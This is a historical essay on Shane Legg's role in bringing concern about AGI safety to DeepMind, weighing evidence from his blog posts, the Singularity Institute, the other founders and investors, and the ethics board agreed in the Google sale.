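Legg expected AGI before he began his doctorate, so the universal AI he studied in Lugano cannot be the source of that belief. His worry about AGI is harder to date. The earliest clear evidence is the pair of blog posts from 2006, halfway through his doctorate, on whether anyone could prove a powerful AI friendly. The dates allow for Hutter's theory having caused the worry, but the content of the posts suggests another source. Legg used Yudkowsky's word "friendly" and was answering the Singularity Institute's programme, so he had already read about the problem there. He used the mathematics of his thesis to argue against the institute's solution. The theory shaped how he disagreed with Yudkowsky, but there is less sign that it caused his worry.

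The same division appears in Legg's 2009 Halloween talk. Wood reports that Legg presented MC-AIXI, which was learning draughts and was to learn chess next, as a sign of progress. But the danger Legg named on his final slide was the lack of a practical theory of friendly AI. Universal AI was part of the reason for expecting powerful machines soon, while the term "friendly AI" came from the Singularity Institute. Wood even gave MC-AIXI as an example of research that people might want to move effort away from to work on friendly AI.

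Legg could have met these ideas on the AGI mailing list as well as on the institute's website. Goertzel's circle argued about them on the list, and Yudkowsky sent his 2006 reply to Hibbard there. Hibbard also posted a *SIAI critique* there, in which he complained that the institute's guidelines for friendly AI were not based on an adequate model of intelligence. He pointed to a rule that the machine must model the process that created it. He argued that a properly intelligent machine would model the world anyway, so the rule only made up for a gap in the theory. Legg later made a similar argument when he said that abstract work on safety would be shaky until people understood AGI.

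Contact with this circle was not enough to make someone alarmed. Goertzel was still an adviser to the Singularity Institute when he rejected its "scary idea" in 2010. In the copy of his essay on the IEET website, he says he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. He and Legg had worked together, read much of the same material and wanted to build the same thing, but they disagreed about how frightened to be. Some of Legg's alarm must therefore have come from his own judgement rather than from his teachers and reading.

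### The prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch

Legg also received a little money from the movement. According to an older copy of his Wikipedia entry, *Shane Legg*, the institute's Canadian branch gave him its $10,000 prize for his dissertation. The entry's only source for this is the introduction to the June 2011 email interview, which mentions the prize straight after the thesis but does not give its date or purpose. If the prize was for the dissertation, Legg won it between June 2008 and June 2011.

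The prize for Legg's thesis makes it harder to treat him and the Singularity Institute as separate influences on DeepMind, because people in the institute's network had decided that he was worth supporting. It cannot have caused the warning in the thesis, which was already finished. The money also didn't win his agreement with the institute, since in August 2009 he wrote that its strategy was almost certain to fail.

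Legg did not always use that connection to talk about danger. In August 2010, a few weeks before DeepMind was founded, he spoke at the Singularity Summit where Hassabis approached Thiel. The conference was run by the people most worried about AGI, but Legg's talk was about the AIQ test and how to measure AGI. *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post by an attendee, called it the most interesting talk of the conference.

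### The other founders and the investors

Several other people could have brought the concern to DeepMind. The table lists the earliest sign of each person's concern about AGI itself, rather than technology in general.

| Person | Earliest sign of concern | When somebody wrote it down | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | blog posts, 2006 | at the time | founder and chief scientist |
| Hassabis | his response to Legg's lecture, 2009 | years later | founder and chief executive |
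| Suleyman | the bargaining with Google, 2013 | years later | founder |
| Tallinn | call with Karnofsky, May 2011 | at the time | investor, about 1% |
| Thiel | $100,000 for the Singularity Institute, 2006 | at the time | largest early investor |

Hassabis is the most important alternative source of the safety orientation, because he ran the company and could have made safety a priority or ignored it. Mallaby, as quoted by Millicosm, writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". His hope for a single secluded project did not come from Legg either. If he already had that hope in 2008, Legg only found a willing listener. But nobody has produced anything from before 2009 in which Hassabis worries about AGI, and the first reported sign of such worry is that Legg's warning impressed him.

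Hassabis's motives were also mixed. Millicosm finds two heroes in the biography, the pure scientist who wants to understand the world and the boy from *Ender's Game* who has to save it, and thinks Hassabis was wrong to try to be both. A pure scientist can carry on despite his fears. When Bostrom once asked Hinton why he did AI research if he thought governments would use it to terrorise people, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

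Suleyman's politics explain a good deal about why DeepMind sought oversight. Millicosm says he was consistently interested in medium and large risks from AI, including a wave of job losses that would cut tax revenue. These risks differ from the risk that a machine escapes its makers' control. Without Legg, DeepMind might still have asked Google for an ethics board, but one focused on patient data, weapons and jobs.

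Thiel is the weakest candidate. His gift to the institute in February 2006 was a matching fund, and seven months later he announced $3.5 million for anti-ageing research. According to Millicosm, he put no more money into DeepMind after late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, though the second reason is odd for that date.

Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, also backed the AGI start-up Vicarious, in a $15 million investment with the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures. In the forum post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, the writer feared that this investment would set off $450 million of similar projects, and that a third of the money would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work on making AI more capable. Vicarious later became part of Alphabet without becoming prominent in safety research. Thiel's backing clearly did not bring a safety programme with it, although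 Vicarious was a much smaller laboratory than DeepMind, so the comparison proves little.

Tallinn cared more about AI safety than any other investor, and he and Karnofsky recorded his views at the time. He said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to alert him to the problem, and that this was by far its most important contribution. He also said that Moshe Looks, whom he called the lead AGI developer at Google, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. A few people at Google therefore knew of the institute's ideas before Google bought DeepMind.

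Tallinn joined only in the second round of investment, after the founders had settled on their mission. If Legg's worry helped draw him in, Tallinn strengthened a concern that already existed at DeepMind.

How much difference Legg made depends on whether these other sources were independent of him. Suppose, for illustration, that without Legg, Hassabis, Suleyman and Tallinn each had a 40% chance of getting the company to bargain with Google over AGI. If those chances were independent of one another, at least one of the three would have succeeded 78% of the time, and Legg could have added at most 22 percentage points. But if Hassabis got his concern about AGI from Legg, and Tallinn invested because of Legg, only Suleyman's 40% chance remains, and Legg could have added up to 60 percentage points.

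### How reliable the accounts are

Mallaby has said that safety was "baked into DeepMind", but his account of 2009 and 2010 relies mostly on what people remembered about fifteen years later. Hassabis had good reason to remember the founding that way. By then his company was competing for researchers who cared about safety and asking governments to trust it, and he had been defending it against the charge that it started a dangerous race.

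None of this means that Mallaby or Hassabis made anything up. Millicosm considers most of the book carefully researched and has no complaint about its treatment of AI. The mistakes Millicosm lists are small, though one concerns this subject. Mallaby writes "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he means Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

Writings and decisions from before the sale are better evidence, because nobody could have adjusted them to suit later opinion. Legg's clearly show his concern about safety. He had warned about superintelligence in a thesis, on a blog, in a talk and in an interview, when doing so could only harm his reputation.

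An outsider who read everything DeepMind put out in its first three years would have had little reason to think the company was worried about safety. Its mission contained no condition about safety, and Hassabis and Legg both spoke about other things at the 2010 summit.

But DeepMind was a secretive start-up in those years, and the founders knew that talk of superintelligence put off the academics they wanted to hire. One would therefore expect the company to stay silent whether or not its founders were worried.

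The bargain with Google is much harder to explain away. Newspapers reported within days of the sale in January 2014 that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board, so the evidence does not depend on anyone's later memory. Asking for the board also risked the sale or its price. The founders were negotiating over hundreds of millions of pounds, and a buyer might have walked away or offered less. Founders who only wanted to look responsible could have published a charter without taking that risk.

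Yudkowsky gave a more sceptical view in October 2013, three months before the sale, in a conversation about his institute's strategy that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded. He thought a reasonable level of concern would go far beyond anything he saw in AI projects. He also said he had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project on the brink of disaster and giving it results that would make its machine safe. Although he knew Legg and had argued with him at length, he was speaking of AI projects in general, and hardly any working laboratory could have met his standard.

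These records support the claim that Legg brought a serious concern about safety to DeepMind, and that by 2013 all three founders cared enough about it to put it into a contract. That is a narrower claim than saying safety was "baked in". The evidence for the years in between is almost entirely recollection.

### The case that Legg's influence was large

Legg is the only founder known to have worried about AGI before he met the others. By 2009 he had thought about the danger for at least three years, argued with the best-known advocate of that concern, and worked out why someone worried about AGI might build it anyway. DeepMind's existence depended on an argument like this, because without one Hassabis could not easily have claimed to take the danger seriously while racing to build AGI.

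Legg was also the right person to pass on the Singularity Institute's concern, because he could explain it in terms of agents, rewards and environments. Hassabis and his recruits were scientists who had little to do with the Institute, but they used those terms every day. By January 2017, Business Insider was reporting that Legg supervised recruitment, helped to decide what DeepMind worked on and led its safety research. Half the people who wrote the gridworlds paper came from Hutter's circle, and without Legg the company would have had less reason to recruit from it.

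The timing also supports crediting Legg. Google started its own deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, but neither focused on the dangers of AGI in those years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide public, came out in July 2014, six months after DeepMind agreed to be sold and too late to affect the sale.

### The case that it was small

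Most of what was distinctive about Legg's background did not matter for safety. The mathematics contributed almost nothing to his warning, and the two men who taught it to him did not reach the same conclusion. His worry came largely from the Singularity Institute, which was also reaching people without his help. It had convinced Tallinn directly, it organised the conference where the founders met Thiel, and it had at least one admirer inside Google. On this view, Legg was one of several people spreading Yudkowsky's ideas, and DeepMind would have heard them from someone else if not from him.

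DeepMind also published no safety research in its first five years, when the company was small and Legg, as one of three people in charge, should have had the most influence. That research began after *Superintelligence* was published, Musk and others had started to fund the field, and OpenAI had appeared as a rival that advertised its concern about safety. Suleyman and Hassabis negotiated over control. The most widely adopted method, learning from human preferences, owed more to Christiano than to Legg or anyone else from Lugano.

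OpenAI is the best example of a laboratory that took up the concern without Legg. Altman and Musk were talking about the dangers of superintelligence by 2015, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book. But they founded OpenAI largely because they did not trust Google with DeepMind, so Legg had an indirect influence on it too. They also founded it nearly two years after Google bought DeepMind. The case that Legg's influence was small is therefore much stronger for the research that began in 2016 than for the promises the founders extracted from Google in 2014. Emails or hiring plans from DeepMind's first three years could show whether Hassabis and Suleyman would have asked for those promises without Legg, but the company has not published any.
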